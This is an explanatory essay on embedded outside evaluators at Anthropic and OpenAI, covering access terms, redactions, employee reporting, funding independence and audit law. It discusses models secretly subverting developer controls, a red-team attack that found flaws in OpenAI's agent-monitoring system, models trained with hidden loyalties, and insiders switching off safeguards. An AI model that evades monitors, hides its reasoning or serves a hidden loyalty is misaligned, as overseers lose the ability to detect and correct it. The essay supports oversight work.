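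Publication terms were difficult to negotiate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The difficulty is partly genuine, since the details of how a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of the models' risks.

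### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. This form of structured transparency relies on people rather than cryptography.

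OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, the research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four, and its team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
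|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Models and records | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
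| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others once OpenAI knows |
| Publication | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without prior approval | Two reports, after OpenAI has reviewed them for confidential information |
| Disputed redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories. METR's main protection is therefore its right to say publicly that a redaction seems unjustified, although readers can't see the missing text and judge for themselves.

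These generous terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

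METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first would look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR would set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that this assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The second would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

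Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who want to monitor and correct training runs, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but an adviser who helps a company improve its product is poorly placed to judge it for the public.

### The criticism of OpenAI's terms

Many safety researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*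 includes their comments and the company's reply.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims.

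The critics are right about the pledge, because an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague. But a narrow assignment has one advantage, which is that readers can see whether the evaluators completed it. Apollo will test four specific claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
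4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo must say which parts it could not check. The third claim will be especially hard to establish because Apollo needs to know that the records are complete, while one bad transcript would be enough to disprove it. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators found that their data was missing a small part of the agents' activity.

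Team size limits what outside evaluators can do, even with full access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement with the resident examiners inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get teams of rotating examiners who follow a well-tested process. He considered METR's access a real step forward but thought the findings should be treated as results from a pilot.

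### Employees as sources

A small team of evaluators can find more misuse if employees tell it where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff hold 100,000 conversations with an internal model in a month, and that ten of them belong to an executive's secret project. Evaluators who read 500 at random have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the ten, and would need to read about 6,700 to have a 50% chance. An employee who knows about the project could direct them to it.

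How safe employees feel therefore matters a great deal. If 20 people know about the project and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the evaluators, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If fear of the consequences cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one will tell them falls to 18%.

Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't use this route to report a manager in confidence. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed private staff interviews.

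Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made these rules more important. The company said the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI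 disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers might have shared secrets unrelated to safety, or OpenAI might have punished them for being too open with the evaluators. Either way, other employees have learned that talking to evaluators can be risky if they misjudge the rules. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would help, and so would an outside person who could rule on doubtful cases before an employee speaks.

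### Who pays and who chooses

Evaluators that rely on a company's money may soften their findings. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though it takes free access and computing from the companies. METR's *Updates* says that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could lose a company's goodwill without going bankrupt, though it would still lose its access.

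Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is harder to reconcile with the open letter. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, the kind of commercial tie the letter rules out. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it would still have an interest in protecting the partnership.

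Refusing money can also be evidence of independence. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. But if a company can buy its assessor, the assessor's staff may have a lot to gain from staying on good terms with that company. Apollo Research has a rule that excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

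Both companies also choose their evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI approves the individual team members too. A company could favour agreeable evaluators without asking them to change a finding, and their published reports wouldn't reveal this. The evaluators chosen so far include some of the industry's more persistent critics, which suggests the companies haven't done this, but either could choose differently in future.

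METR gains some power by seeing confidential material from several competing companies. A leak could help attackers, and a biased judgment could hurt one company and help another. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The recursive oversight problem is milder here than in surveillance, since METR can't shut a company down and its reports are public. Having several evaluators examine the same question, as the open letter recommends, would help further.

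### Looking for misuse by the developer

Most of this work is about whether models obey their developers, but developers could still misuse models that obey them perfectly.

At OpenAI, Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against "their developers' intentions". If an engineer secretly trained a model to favour his own interests over the company's, this hidden loyalty would conflict with what OpenAI intended, and Apollo might find signs of it in the training data. But if the chief executive ordered the hidden loyalty, the model would be carrying out its developer's intentions, so it could pass a test for disobedience.

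Secret exclusive use is even further outside the evaluators' assignments. A small group might use a powerful internal model to plan a political campaign or break into a rival's computers. This wouldn't require a deceptive model, or even a failure of its safeguards if the group had permission to switch them off. To detect such use, evaluators would need to know who had access to each version, who had approved exemptions, and what the users asked for. OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo could come across such records while reviewing internal use, but it isn't looking for them.

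METR's position at Anthropic is better suited to this. Its agreement covers the company's practices as well as its models, and its access resembles that of an internal risk team. However, METR can't see customer data, so it could not catch a powerful customer's misuse that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may hide from Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) bears more directly on power. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If one company's AI could do most of that research, the company might pull far ahead of everyone else, and outsiders would have trouble seeing it happen. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

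Evaluators could also check for misuse by the developer without new technology. They could compare the list of everyone who can use a model without safeguards with the server logs, and ask who approved each person's access. They could also search training data for examples that teach a model to favour a particular person. A careful insider might hide both kinds of evidence, but would need help from more people, any of whom might talk.

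### After a bad finding

METR published its review of automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it described. The review's finding was mild, so the delay probably did little harm. But a warning that a company's current model was dangerous could arrive just as late, after the company had trained a successor.

As announced, the agreements give evaluators a right to publish but no power to stop a release or a training run. Publication can still have an effect. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has good reason to fix flaws like these, but less reason to act on a finding that would set its work back by months or expose its own leaders.

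The open letter's demand for direct access to the board matters most in such a case, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, while the readers of a public report may have no power to act. But the board may share the chief executive's interests, and evaluators whose access depends on the company may hesitate to bypass its management. Anthropic and OpenAI both entered these arrangements voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them.

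Under laws that require audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, a company can't stop being audited because it dislikes a report, and competitors subject to the same law can't gain an advantage by refusing audits. But if the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, it keeps much of its influence over the auditor. The law also has to give auditors access to more than documents prepared for them, or they will have to rely on what the company tells them.

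Government could choose the auditors instead, but this would give officials a view into companies they may want to punish or control. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June directive suspended its models, and the president had removed most members of the surveillance oversight board the year before. As a compromise, a law could set the conditions that evaluators must meet, and an independent body could assign them and pay them from a fee on all developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem, "as always, is money", which the fee would address.

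The law could also let evaluators report problems without giving them the power to shut a company down. If they reported a serious problem, the company might have to answer in writing within a week, and a court could order a temporary halt if the answer was inadequate, so the company could not simply ignore them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
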